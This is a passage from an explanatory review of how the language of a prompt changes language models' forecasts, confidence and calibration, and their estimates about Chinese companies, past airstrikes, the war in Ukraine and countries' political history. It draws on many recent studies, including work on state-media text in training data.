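The direction of the change depended on the model family. The chat version's Skew was 5.6 to 16.2 points lower in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and 15.2 to 40.9 points higher in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family. Cho and Koshiyama also tested one pair from Google's Gemma family, where Skew rose by 53.5 points, and one from Mistral, where it fell by 2.8. Most of these changes are far larger than the usual difference between languages.

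Post-training does not always make the two probabilities more consistent with each other. The paper says post-training reduced the bias in all five Qwen pairs, but in two of them the bias moved further from zero. It went from +0.4 to −15.5 for Qwen3-4B and from −12.4 to −21.4 for Qwen3-1.7B.

The sizes of the changes are also uncertain, because base models often fail to answer in the required format. Only about 60% of answers from the two larger Llama base models were usable, and only 11% from the Mistral base model. The pairs within a family are not fully independent, since a company probably uses similar methods for all its models.

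These results make post-training a plausible source of differences between languages, but they do not test whether it is one. If most post-training examples were in English, post-training might reduce the English Skew and leave the Korean Skew almost unchanged. Repeating the eleven comparisons in Korean would show whether this happens.

### Other rules of probability

Cho and Koshiyama tested two more rules in ten languages, using Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini Flash 3. One is that two events together cannot be more likely than either alone. For example, a model should not give a higher probability to "Brazil's central bank cuts its rate and the currency falls" than to "Brazil's central bank cuts its rate".

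Averaged over the ten languages, Sonnet broke this rule 0.5% of the time and Haiku 8.5%. Haiku's rate was 5% in English and 15% in Chinese. The published rates for individual languages are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 comparisons per language. If so, Haiku made only one error in English and three in Chinese.

The other rule is that a probability should move in the direction the evidence supports. If a model is told that inflation in Brazil has fallen, and then that unemployment has risen as well, its probability of a rate cut should go up at each step. The models' probabilities often moved in the wrong direction, at an average rate of 30.3% for Haiku, 34.6% for Sonnet and 36.9% for Gemini.

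For Gemini, the rate was 33% in English and 47% in Japanese. With 72 comparisons in each language, the 14-point difference has a standard error of about 8 points. This makes it weak evidence, especially because Japanese had the highest of Gemini's ten rates. The Japanese prompts kept the instructions in English, as did the German, French and Hindi prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language.

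These rates do not show whether a model breaks the rules on the same questions in each language.

### How sure a model sounds

Many users will see a sentence such as "I'm fairly sure the bank will cut its rate" rather than a percentage. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied such phrases in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They gave three models from 2024 the same 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in each language. The prompts contained ten worked examples, five expressing certainty and five expressing doubt. Human raters classified the phrases GPT-4o used as weak, moderate or strong, and programs trained on those ratings classified the other two models' phrases.

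GPT-4o sounded much surer in some languages than in others. In English, 42% of its phrases were strong, compared with 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. In Japanese, 59% were weak. Rathi and colleagues point out that linguists have found similar differences among human speakers.

But GPT-4o was less accurate in Mandarin, where it got 76% of the questions right, compared with 81% in English. When it used a strong phrase, it was wrong 18% of the time in Mandarin and 11% of the time in English. Given how often it used strong phrases in each language, about 14 in every 100 Mandarin answers were both confident and wrong, compared with about 5 in every 100 English answers.

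GPT-4o was wrong less often when it used strongly confident phrases than it was overall, so those phrases gave some indication of its accuracy. Llama 3.1-70B's did not, and in English its error rate was 36% when it used such phrases and 33% overall.

The smaller Llama 3.1-8B had the worst result, with 77% of its strong German answers wrong. But its overall accuracy in German was 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model may have had trouble with the task's format, in which case the result is weak evidence about its confidence in German.

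Rathi and colleagues also tested how people respond to these phrases. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese, and gave them difficult geography questions, half in that language and half in English. Participants saw only the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. When the phrase was strong, they relied on the answer 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

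Participants were also more willing to rely on answers with weak phrases in Japanese than in English, so GPT-4o's more frequent hedging in Japanese may do little to protect its readers. Rathi and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying how often participants rely on strong phrases by how often answers containing those phrases are wrong. For GPT-4o, the risk is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation combines two tasks, exam questions and geography trivia, and leaves out how often the model uses a strong phrase in each language.

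Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to judge phrases expressing an AI's confidence in its answer. For each phrase, participants gave the lowest and highest chance that the AI seemed to assign to its answer. The average range was 39% to 61% in English, 34% to 60% in Japanese, 41% to 66% in Chinese and 47% to 69% in Italian. An AI model had written the phrases separately in each language, so these differences could come from the phrases as well as the readers.

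Japanese speakers gave the most confident phrases lower numbers than speakers of the other languages did. This seems to conflict with their greater willingness to rely on an AI's answer in Japanese, but the two studies used different phrases and asked different questions. Terranova and colleagues asked what the AI seemed to believe, while Rathi and colleagues asked whether the reader would act on its answer. A Japanese reader might see a hedge as ordinary politeness and rely on the answer anyway.

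### Calibration outside English

A percentage avoids the problem of interpreting words, but it can still be wrong. Studies of factual questions usually treat confidence as the model's probability that its own answer is right. They then measure the average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as the expected calibration error.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured this error for eight model families in more than 100 languages. Calibration was worse outside English. For Llama 3, the average error was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. Models process text through a series of layers, and some of the problem arises late in that series. Confidence estimates from layers shortly before the last were better calibrated than those from the last layer.

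According to *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), a 2022 study by Ahuja and colleagues similarly found worse calibration in languages with little training text and in languages that differ greatly from English.

Terranova and colleagues compared several ways of measuring confidence. They tested 23 versions of open models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of the seven languages. They used four measures:

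- the token probability of the chosen letter, A, B, C or D
- the share of ten repeated answers that agreed
- a verbal hedge, converted into a probability using the native speakers' ratings
- a stated percentage.

Averaged over all the methods, calibration was better in English than in every other language, although the difference between English and French was not statistically significant. Calibration still differed by language after adjustment for accuracy, so lower accuracy outside English does not fully explain the gap.

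Stated percentages, the form most forecasts take, had the worst calibration of the four methods and showed the fewest clear differences between languages. Terranova and colleagues made 84 comparisons for each method, covering 21 pairs of languages and four measures of performance. Only 10 were significant for stated percentages, compared with 46 for token probabilities. But the results for stated percentages varied more, which makes real differences harder to detect.

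The models also tended to choose multiples of five, such as 25%, 50% and 75%. This can distort comparisons between languages. A model that used only those three numbers would round both 51% and 62% to 50%, hiding an 11-point gap. It would round 63% to 75%, however, so the 1-point gap between 62% and 63% would become 25 points.

Token probabilities were the best calibrated in the multiple-choice test, where the model had to choose a letter. In a test of five models with no answer options, token probabilities had an average error of 54%, compared with 49% for verbal hedges. Only about a quarter of the answers were right, so both methods greatly overstated the models' accuracy. A Yes-or-No forecast is closer to the multiple-choice test because the model can answer in one word.

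These results may overstate the problem for the best systems of late 2026, because Terranova and colleagues tested only fairly small models, and calibration improved with size. Even so, a developer who has checked calibration only in English cannot assume it is as good in Hindi or Japanese.

### When confidence should differ

If a model is more accurate in one language than in another, equal confidence in both must be too high or too low in at least one. Llama 3.1-8B got 59% of the exam questions right in English and 42% in Mandarin. If it stated 59% confidence in every answer, its confidence would match its accuracy in English but be 17 points too high in Mandarin. Its average Brier score in Mandarin would be about 0.03 worse than if it stated 42%, a difference as large as the gap between Halawi and colleagues' forecasting system and the human crowd.

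*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* examines systems that use confidence to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger, more expensive one. If the small model is overconfident in Mandarin, it will answer too many Mandarin questions that should go to the larger model. Setting a separate confidence threshold for each language could reduce the problem.

When a model answers a forecasting question in English and Mandarin, both probabilities refer to the same event. On an exam question, the model may choose A in English and B in Mandarin, so its two confidence figures refer to different answers. If a model knows less in Mandarin, its Mandarin forecasts should stay closer to the overall frequency of such events, but they should not be higher or lower on average.

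Suppose 30 out of 100 interest rate decisions are cuts. In English, a model recalls enough about the individual banks to assign a 60% chance of a cut to 40 decisions and a 10% chance to the other 60. These forecasts are well calibrated and have an average Brier score of 0.15. In Chinese, it recalls nothing useful about the individual banks, so its best forecast is 30% every time, which gives a score of 0.21.

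Now suppose training makes the Chinese forecasts as extreme as the English ones without improving the model's recall. The model gives 60% to 40 decisions and 10% to the other 60, as it does in English, but it chooses which decisions get which forecast at random. The Chinese score worsens to 0.27, so the forecasts are less useful than before, even though they now look as confident as the English ones.

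If training instead helped the model recall the same facts in Chinese, the model could make the same forecasts in both languages and score 0.15 in each. Until then, its more cautious Chinese forecasts are right given what it can recall in Chinese.

### Ranges and refusals

A model can also express uncertainty by giving a range instead of a single number. Lu, Song and Zhang tested two models, which gave change a higher probability when prompted in Chinese. According to Dolan, the models also gave significantly more score ranges in Chinese and more often answered that it depended on the situation. Dolan does not say how large the difference was.

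Lu, Song and Zhang interpret this as part of a holistic style of thinking that tolerates ambiguity. A simpler explanation is that the models were less likely to follow instructions to choose one number in Chinese. Both models, gpt-4-1106-preview and ERNIE-3.5-8K-0205, are now outdated. Sun and Wang found little effect of language in eight newer models but did not test for ranges.

GPT-4o used strong phrases almost twice as often in Mandarin as in English, so the result also does not mean that models are generally less certain in Chinese. The two studies used very different tasks, with exam questions in one and measures from cultural psychology in the other. A forecasting study should therefore record ranges, verbal hedges and percentages separately.

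Discarding forecasts given as ranges can create an apparent difference between languages. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times in Chinese, giving 40% in 70 runs and "50–70%" in the other 30. Its average forecast is 40% if researchers discard the ranges and 46% if they use the midpoints. Suppose the same model answers in English with 40% in 70 runs and 60% in the other 30, which also averages 46%. Discarding the ranges would make its forecast look 6 points lower in Chinese than in English.

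Refusals cause a similar problem. Cho and Koshiyama treat an answer of exactly 50 as a refusal and leave it out when they calculate Skew. This excluded between 2% and 30% of answers, depending on the model. Some of these may have been real forecasts, since 50% is reasonable for many of the scenarios. Including them changed the English results only slightly, by at most 1.3 points.

Refusals can matter more when researchers compare accuracy. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.10 on 80 easy questions and 0.25 on 20 hard ones. Its overall score is 0.13. If it makes the same forecasts in Chinese but declines to answer the hard questions, its Chinese score will be 0.10, and it will seem to forecast better in Chinese. To avoid this, researchers can compare scores only on the questions the model answers in both languages, and report the refusals separately. They can also count each refusal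 as a forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

### Tests on real events

There appears to be no published study that asks models the same forecasting questions in several languages and scores the answers against real outcomes.

The closest test may be *TiEBe* (2025), which tests nine models on notable events from 2015 to 2025 in many countries. The questions are in English and, for countries where English is not an official language, also in the local official language. Models must answer in the language of the question. Because *TiEBe* tests recall of past events, it can show whether models remember more in one language, but not whether they would have forecast the events better in it.

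A forecasting version would need enough questions about events after the training cut-off to detect a difference between languages. Suppose the events happen 30% of the time, the forecasts are also around 30%, and the English and Chinese forecasts for a question typically differ by 10 percentage points. The difference in Brier score then has a standard deviation of about 0.09 across questions. With 340 unrelated questions, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.005, so a true difference of 0.01 would be just detectable. Halawi and colleagues used 914 questions, so a test of this size is realistic.

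Checking calibration in each language would take more questions, because only some of the forecasts fall near any given percentage. If a model gave a probability of about 70% on 30 Chinese questions, the share of those events that happened would have a standard error of 8 percentage points, which is too large to tell whether such events happen 70% or 60% of the time. With 300 such forecasts, the standard error would fall to about 2.6 points, which is small enough to tell the two apart.

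## Forecasts and estimates about particular countries and conflicts

Models learn about the world from text, so the language of a question might matter most for subjects covered in only one language. A small company in central China or an airstrike on a village may get such limited coverage, while news about Brazil's central bank appears in many languages. The only study here that collected real forecasts and varied the prompt language mainly compared two models. The other experiments with prompt language asked models about past events or asked them for political judgements.

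### ChatGPT and DeepSeek on Chinese companies

Investors tend to favour companies from their own country, a habit known as home bias. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, found the opposite in language models. They asked both OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they call ChatGPT, and China's DeepSeek R1 to forecast the share price and earnings per share of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for 31 December 2024, and to write a short description of each company's business. The main prompts were in English. The developers say the models' training data ended in June and July 2024, so the models could not have memorized the outcomes.

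ChatGPT gave higher forecasts and described the companies in more positive terms. The table shows averages in yuan, calculated from the published results.

| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | 21.97 | 19.55 | 19.28 |
| Size of the error in share price | 9.92 | 8.83 | |
| Earnings per share | 1.17 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Size of the error in earnings per share | 4.48 | 2.67 | |

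The 2.42 yuan gap in the share price forecasts is about 12.5% of the average actual price. ChatGPT's errors were about 12% larger than DeepSeek's for prices and 68% larger for earnings.

Neither model was accurate. Bohui Zhang (2026), in a discussion of *When LLMs Go Abroad*, notes that DeepSeek's average price error was more than 40% of the average price, and asks whether such forecasts are reliable. The earnings errors were even larger, at several times the average earnings. Half of the earnings forecasts were between 0.42 and 1.25 yuan, so a few extreme cases probably account for much of the average error.

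The main prompt gave the company's name and stock code but not its current share price, so the models had to recall or guess the price before forecasting a change. If a company's shares had fallen since most of the English text about it appeared, ChatGPT could give a higher number because it recalled an old price, not because it was more optimistic about the company. The prompt also asked whether the price would rise. Those answers would help to distinguish these two explanations, but the main results omit them.

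All the forecasts also share one target date, so a market-wide move affects thousands of them at once. In slides about the study, Wang, Cao and Yi (2026) note that the main Shanghai share index rose 12.9% in the second half of 2024. If prices had risen much further, ChatGPT's higher forecasts might have been more accurate than DeepSeek's. Zhang therefore recommends repeating the test on other dates and with other pairs of American and Chinese models. Cao and colleagues tried one other American model, ChatGPT-5 nano, whose price forecasts were 1.66 yuan higher than DeepSeek's.

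### Whether missing news explains the gap

Cao and colleagues argue that ChatGPT lacked information published in Chinese. Between June 2022 and June 2024, Chinese outlets published an average of 26.9 articles about each company, compared with 1.7 in American outlets. For negative articles, the averages were 14.6 and 0.8. In one example from the slides, China's securities regulator sent a critical letter to the company Hubei Wuchangyu. Many Chinese articles covered the company's violations, while a search of Google News found one general article that did not mention them.

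Cao and colleagues measure the imbalance by subtracting the number of negative American articles from the number of negative Chinese ones and dividing by the total. A value of 1 means that all the negative coverage was Chinese, and 0 means that it was evenly split. They do the same for positive articles. ChatGPT's price forecasts were about 3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's when all the negative coverage was Chinese, and about 0.7 yuan lower when all the positive coverage was Chinese. This is the pattern that missing news would produce, because a model's forecasts will be too high if it lacks bad news and too low if it lacks good news.

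The evidence is weaker for earnings. Cao and colleagues write that ChatGPT was also more pessimistic than DeepSeek about earnings when good news was mostly in Chinese. But their results imply that ChatGPT's earnings forecasts were still about 0.30 yuan higher than DeepSeek's in such cases, compared with 0.40 yuan higher overall. So the news measure accounts for only part of the difference.

Companies also listed in the United States have to publish more information in English. The gap for these companies was 31% smaller for prices and 55% smaller for earnings. However, the reported standard error for the change in the price gap is 0.05 yuan, compared with 0.72 for the overall gap. Such a precise estimate is surprising for a small subgroup, so the method may understate the uncertainty.

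The most direct test gave both models short summaries of all the available Chinese news articles about each company from the previous two years. With these summaries in the prompt, ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by 3.2 yuan on average, and the two models no longer differed significantly on prices, earnings or tone. ChatGPT's price forecasts were now 0.8 yuan lower than the other model's (95% confidence interval roughly 2.5 yuan lower to 0.9 yuan higher), so the added news may have made ChatGPT the more pessimistic model.

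After DeepSeek received a long list of articles, its average price forecast changed by only 0.002 yuan. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepSeek already had the information. But such a small change is surprising, because DeepSeek's forecasts changed slightly even when the researchers repeated the original prompts a week later.

Cao and colleagues also conclude that the news was missing from ChatGPT's training data. They expect that if the model had already learned the news weakly, adding it to the prompt would close only part of the gap. This does not follow, because Diskind and colleagues found that models often store facts they fail to recall, and a summary in the prompt would supply such a fact just as well as one the model had never seen. Zhang offers another explanation, that DeepSeek may have learned from more conversations with Chinese users. News in the prompt could outweigh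 that difference too.

Two other comparisons fit the idea that the gap depends on information about particular companies. The models' forecasts did not differ significantly for 5,844 American companies, which English-language media cover well. They also did not differ for 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, so a Chinese name alone does not seem to make ChatGPT more optimistic. The models probably could not make meaningful forecasts for companies that do not exist, an issue Zhang raises, but the test only needs to show whether both models guess in the same way.

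More information does not always improve a forecast. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* asked models whether deaths in armed conflicts would rise, and measured English-language coverage of 22 countries. Israel had 63.9 articles per violent event or protest, and Myanmar had 0.29. Llama 3.3-70B predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least coverage, but deaths rose in only 53. GPT-4o never predicted a rise in the four countries with the most coverage, so it missed all five that occurred.

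Both models did worse overall when the prompt included the number of events in each of the three previous months. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed rises and false alarms, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.33 to 0.17 and Llama's from 0.37 to 0.25. A simple statistical model that used recent deaths and events, without the country's name, scored 0.40. The results may differ from those of the company study because the models received a different kind of information. A news summary can include a regulator's accusation that a company misled investors, while here the models had to work out what three event counts implied for future deaths.

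### The same forecasts requested in Mandarin

The company study mostly compares models, but in one test Cao and colleagues repeated the forecasts with a Mandarin prompt and again compared ChatGPT with DeepSeek.

| ChatGPT minus DeepSeek | English prompt | Mandarin prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price (yuan) | 2.42 | 1.52 | 37% |
| Earnings per share (yuan) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 38% |
| Positive tone of the description | 0.112 | 0.079 | 30% |

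Cao and colleagues emphasize that most of the gap remained, so the English prompt cannot be its only cause. But the gap shrank by more than a third, which suggests that prompt language can matter for real forecasts. This is consistent with the idea that a Mandarin question helps ChatGPT retrieve some Chinese information that it does not use in English.

The evidence is clearer for earnings than for prices. If the errors in the English and Mandarin estimates are independent, the reduction of 0.15 yuan in the earnings gap has a standard error of about 0.04, and the reduction of 0.90 yuan in the price gap has a standard error of about 0.97. The true standard errors could be smaller, because the same companies appear in both tests.

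The published results also give only the difference between the models in each language. The gap could have shrunk because ChatGPT's forecasts fell in Mandarin, because DeepSeek's rose, or both. If both models had raised their forecasts by 5 yuan in Mandarin, the gap would not have changed. To find the effect of language, a researcher would need to compare each model's Mandarin forecasts with its English ones.

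The prompts also differ in wording. The Mandarin prompt instructs the model to evaluate the company using its existing knowledge, which the main English prompt does not. The English version forbids "random numbers", while the Mandarin version forbids made-up data. These differences could affect how readily a model guesses.

In another test, Cao and colleagues let both models search the web, which reduced the price gap by 78%. However, OpenAI and DeepSeek released these models in 2025, after the target date, so the models could have found the actual share price online. This makes the test poor evidence about forecasting.

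### Deaths in past airstrikes

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 in different languages how many people had died in particular airstrikes. The study tests estimates of past events, but a model's forecasts about a conflict may depend on what it recalls of earlier attacks.

Steinert and Kazenwadel asked in Hebrew and Arabic about 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinian targets, and in Turkish and Kurdish about 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets. Each question gave the date and place of the airstrike, for example the Nuseirat refugee camp on 21 August 2014. They asked every question 50 times in each of its two languages. GPT-3.5 translated the prompts and answers, and native speakers checked a sample.

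The estimates were lower in the language of the side that carried out the airstrike, by 34% between Hebrew and Arabic and 33% between Turkish and Kurdish, with standard errors of 11 and 12 percentage points. In a 2023 preprint of the same study, Kazenwadel and Steinert gave a figure of 27%.

Steinert and Kazenwadel calculate these percentages relative to the midpoint of the two estimates. If GPT-3.5 gave 100 deaths in Arabic, a 34% difference would mean about 71 in Hebrew, or 29% fewer.

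The model also denied that an airstrike had happened, or described a different event, more often in the attacker's language. It gave 50 such answers in Hebrew compared with 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish compared with none in Kurdish. Many of the Turkish answers described 13 Turkish captives whom the Kurdish militant group PKK had killed in a cave. Steinert and Kazenwadel left these answers out of the main comparison. Counting them as zero deaths would raise the average difference to more than 50%, but an answer about the wrong event is not an estimate that nobody died.

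The study's estimates were higher in Arabic than in Hebrew, and higher in Kurdish than in Turkish. Arabic and Kurdish are the languages of the people under attack, whose media have more reason to report the deaths. The pattern does not depend on which language has more speakers, since Arabic has far more than Hebrew but Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish.

The lower Hebrew estimates were probably more accurate on average than the Arabic ones. Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up Arabic news reports from the days after the Israeli airstrikes and found death tolls close to those in an international database of conflicts. GPT-3.5's estimates in both languages were well above the news figures. The model may have given figures for deadlier, better-known airstrikes or for a whole war. Extensive coverage of a conflict can therefore make a model's estimates less accurate if the model cannot match each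 report to the right event.

Language models had few death tolls to recall from Turkish news. Only one of the 50 Turkish airstrikes had a Turkish report with a death toll, and that report mentioned one death, while the database recorded five.

Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the test with GPT-4 on ten airstrikes from each conflict. GPT-4's estimates were again lower in the attacker's language, although it gave exact numbers less often. No one appears to have published a repeat of these questions on models from 2025 or 2026.

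### Newer models and the war in Ukraine

The closest recent test, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), concerns political judgements. Chupilkin asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, ten favouring Russia's position and ten favouring Ukraine's. Each model responded to each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, giving 67,200 answers in total.

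The score is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so it can range from −100 to 100. The models favoured Ukraine's position in every language, but less strongly in Russian (−45.0) than in Ukrainian (−70.5). That gap of 25.5 points is large for answers to the same statements. The Mandarin score was −42.7, slightly closer to the Russian position than the Russian-language score.

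There is an enormous amount of news about the war in both Russian and Ukrainian, so a shortage is unlikely to be the cause. Reports in the two languages differ in what they emphasize and whom they blame. Counting articles, the main measure in the study of Chinese companies, can miss such differences. Zhang makes a similar point about that study, saying that American and Chinese outlets may cover different companies, report different facts about the same company, or interpret the same facts differently.

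Chupilkin also found that countries whose official languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers tended to give Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors). But the least pro-Ukrainian score, −27.3, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little written text. A model that is weak in a language may give middling answers to every statement, which also moves the score towards zero. Weaker language skills could therefore explain some of the worldwide pattern, though not the results in Russian and Mandarin.

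Other studies suggest that the language has to be connected to the dispute to have much effect. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), asking about tensions between the United States and China in Mandarin moved all 11 models towards China's position. Asking in Portuguese, which is not associated with either side, had about one-seventh of the effect.

The direction of the effect is still hard to predict. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. DeepSeek's model passed five in Chinese but one in English. The test penalizes Beijing's position, so a model that simply repeated the views most common in each language should have done better in English. In a simulated international crisis in *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), switching from English to Turkish made Llama 4 much more coercive and Gemini 3.1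 Pro much less so, while GPT-4o showed no significant change.

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that four models rarely changed their position on a dispute when the language changed. This does not necessarily conflict with the other results, because a model's confidence can fall without its position changing, just as a forecast can move from 90% to 60% and still favour Yes.

### Scoring countries' political history

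*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) found that the effect of language was small. Its title comes from a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only when the state and civil society are both strong and keep each other in balance. Songhori asked four models to score the power of the state and of civil society over the course of countries' histories, usually decade by decade.

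A written rubric defines both scales, which run from 0 to 10. For the state, 0–2 means no effective central authority, 5–6 means a working bureaucracy and army with limited reach, and 9–10 means overwhelming control over society. For society, 0–2 means people are isolated and unorganized, and 9–10 means they keep the state in check everywhere. For each period, the model lists the main events and trends, then gives the two scores. The prompt includes its scores for all earlier periods.

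Songhori ran this in English for 12 countries and repeated it in a local language for five of them: Chile (in Spanish), China, France, Iran (in Persian) and Lebanon (in Arabic). The path of the four models' average score typically differed between languages by 0.3 to 0.5 points, and the largest difference was 0.53, for Iran. Each country's scores also mostly rose and fell at the same times in both languages.

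Songhori describes these differences as small compared with those between models. The comparison is rough, because the study measures the language difference in points and the models' agreement with a coefficient, which was about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Averaging four models also reduces the language difference. If language moved each model's scores by about 1 point in unrelated directions, the average would typically move by only 0.5. A user who relies on one model could see a larger difference than the study reports. But some of the 0.3 to 0.5 points could be ordinary variation between runs, which a second set of English runs would reveal.

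A more basic problem, Songhori notes, is that the models often wrote their reasoning and summaries of events in English even when the prompts were in another language. The Persian prompt about Iran may therefore have led to much the same English analysis as the English prompt. The study shows that these scores were fairly stable across prompt languages, but not what would happen if the models also reasoned in Persian.

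### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, including how much the news coverage depends on language.

| Study | Subject | Coverage | Difference between prompt languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Future share prices and earnings | Mostly in Chinese | The gap between two models is over a third smaller in Mandarin |
| Steinert and Kazenwadel | Deaths in past airstrikes | More deaths reported in the language of the group under attack | About a third |
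| Chupilkin | Judgements about the war in Ukraine | Extensive in both languages, but with different views | 25.5 points out of a possible 200 |
| Songhori | Political history of whole countries | Histories in many languages | 0.3 to 0.5 points on scales from 0 to 10 |

Unequal coverage explains part of the pattern. A model's sources may cover the history of the French state in many languages, but the death toll of a single airstrike in only one or two. The most detailed coverage of the firm with the Brazilian loan is probably in Portuguese, but the questions were asked in English and Chinese.

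Under the coverage explanation, asking in Chinese can change a forecast by helping the model recall a Chinese article, but only if the model saw the article in training. The Mandarin test suggests that some of ChatGPT's gap with DeepSeek comes from information that ChatGPT learned but recalls only when asked in Chinese, but how much is unclear without each model's separate forecasts. State media in the training data could also make a model's answers differ between languages, even when it recalls the same events in both.

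Improvements in models are a less convincing explanation. GPT-3.5 is very old, and the small differences Songhori found come mostly from much newer models. But Chupilkin found large differences with models from 2026, so newer models do not give the same answer in every language on every subject. They may still be better at recalling an airstrike's death toll, but nobody seems to have tested this.

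The language of reasoning could explain why Songhori's results were so stable. If a model works through a question in English whatever the prompt language, it may recall the same events and reach a similar answer. Newer reasoning models might therefore give more consistent forecasts than GPT-3.5, which answered the airstrike questions without a separate reasoning stage. But those forecasts could be wrong in every prompt language if the best evidence is in a language other than English.

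The effect of language also depends on the type of question. A death toll depends on one fact, so recalling the wrong airstrike can change the whole answer, while a score for a decade of French history combines so many facts that forgetting one makes little difference. Language may matter even less when the prompt contains the necessary text. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025) tested models on classifying conflict reports with prompts in seven languages. Proprietary models classified the reports consistently across languages, while open models were much less consistent.

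Forecasts can be of either type. A forecast of whether a company will report a loss may depend on one article about an investigation, while a forecast of whether Brazil's central bank will cut its rate depends on inflation, growth, the exchange rate and the bank's past decisions. If these explanations are right, language should affect the first forecast more.

A forecasting study could test this with 100 questions about subjects covered mainly in Arabic media, such as local politics in Iraq, and 100 about subjects with similar coverage in Arabic and English, such as oil prices. It would ask every question in both languages, first without news and then with the same articles.

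The study should compare the typical size of the gaps, regardless of direction, because gaps in opposite directions would cancel out in an average. Suppose that, after allowing for variation between runs, the typical gap is 12 points for the Iraqi questions and 5 for the oil questions. If adding the articles reduces the Iraqi gap to 5 points, differences in the information the model recalls probably caused the extra 7 points. If the gap stays at 12, the researcher could have the model reason in the same language every time and see whether the gap shrinks.

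## Why the language of a prompt could change a forecast

Suppose a researcher checks the translation of the question about Brazil's interest rate, averages many runs, and still gets 30% in English and 60% in Chinese. The model may have learned different things from English and Chinese text, or it may fail to retrieve in one language a fact that it learned in the other. It may also reason in a different language, or infer the user's background from the language and adjust its answer. Several of these causes can act at once. Almost all the evidence for them comes from factual and political questions, so their effect on forecasts hasn't been well measured.

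### State media in the training text

Texts in different languages report different facts and take different sides. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced one such difference from government control of the media to the answers of commercial models. They needed six studies because companies do not disclose their models' training data.

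The first study compared Chinese state-coordinated media with CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX (1.64%) shared enough five-word sequences with state media to count as a match, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that newspapers, apps and ordinary websites repeat the same official phrasing. A developer who removed only the official sites would therefore miss much of that phrasing.

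The second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on state-media text by giving them the first half of distinctive phrases from it. The models completed these phrases correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general web.

In the third study, which provides the causal evidence, Waight and colleagues gave an open model, Llama 2, extra training on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its Chinese answers about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the retrained one called it a democracy. The effect was weaker in English. The researchers warn in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents influence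 a model more than older ones, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of the same text in ordinary training.

The fourth and fifth studies compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English. Nine human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of pairs. They did not know the purpose of the comparison or the source of each answer. The percentage measures how often the answers differed in that direction, not how much they differed. The pattern also appeared with questions from real users, and it grew with model size.

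The last study covered 37 countries. Models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English where the media were less free, but there was little difference where the media were free. Because the models in the study are now out of date, the researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries and found the same pattern.

This is good evidence that slanted text can make a model's answers differ between languages. Countries with a free press do not show the same gap, which fits this explanation. But the comparison between countries is only a correlation. The GPT-5.5 test used only languages with at least 70% of their speakers in a single country, so that each language could be linked to one government. A question in one of these languages is also an unusually strong clue to the asker's nationality, so a model that adapts to its user could produce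 the same pattern.

None of the six studies collected probability estimates. A model that describes a government more warmly in Chinese might also give that government a higher probability of meeting its growth target, or the probability might stay the same.

### Facts that are easier to reach in one language

Cao and colleagues' experiment with added news did not show whether ChatGPT had never learned the Chinese news or had learned it but failed to retrieve it. Asking a model the same factual questions in two languages helps distinguish these explanations, because a model that knows a fact in only one of the languages has stored it but failed to retrieve it in the other.

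For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from exams in 86 countries, and translated each into English. They separated knowledge that is the same everywhere, such as mathematics, from well-documented facts about a place and from facts found mainly in local sources, such as the names of traditional instruments. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first in the original language and then in English.

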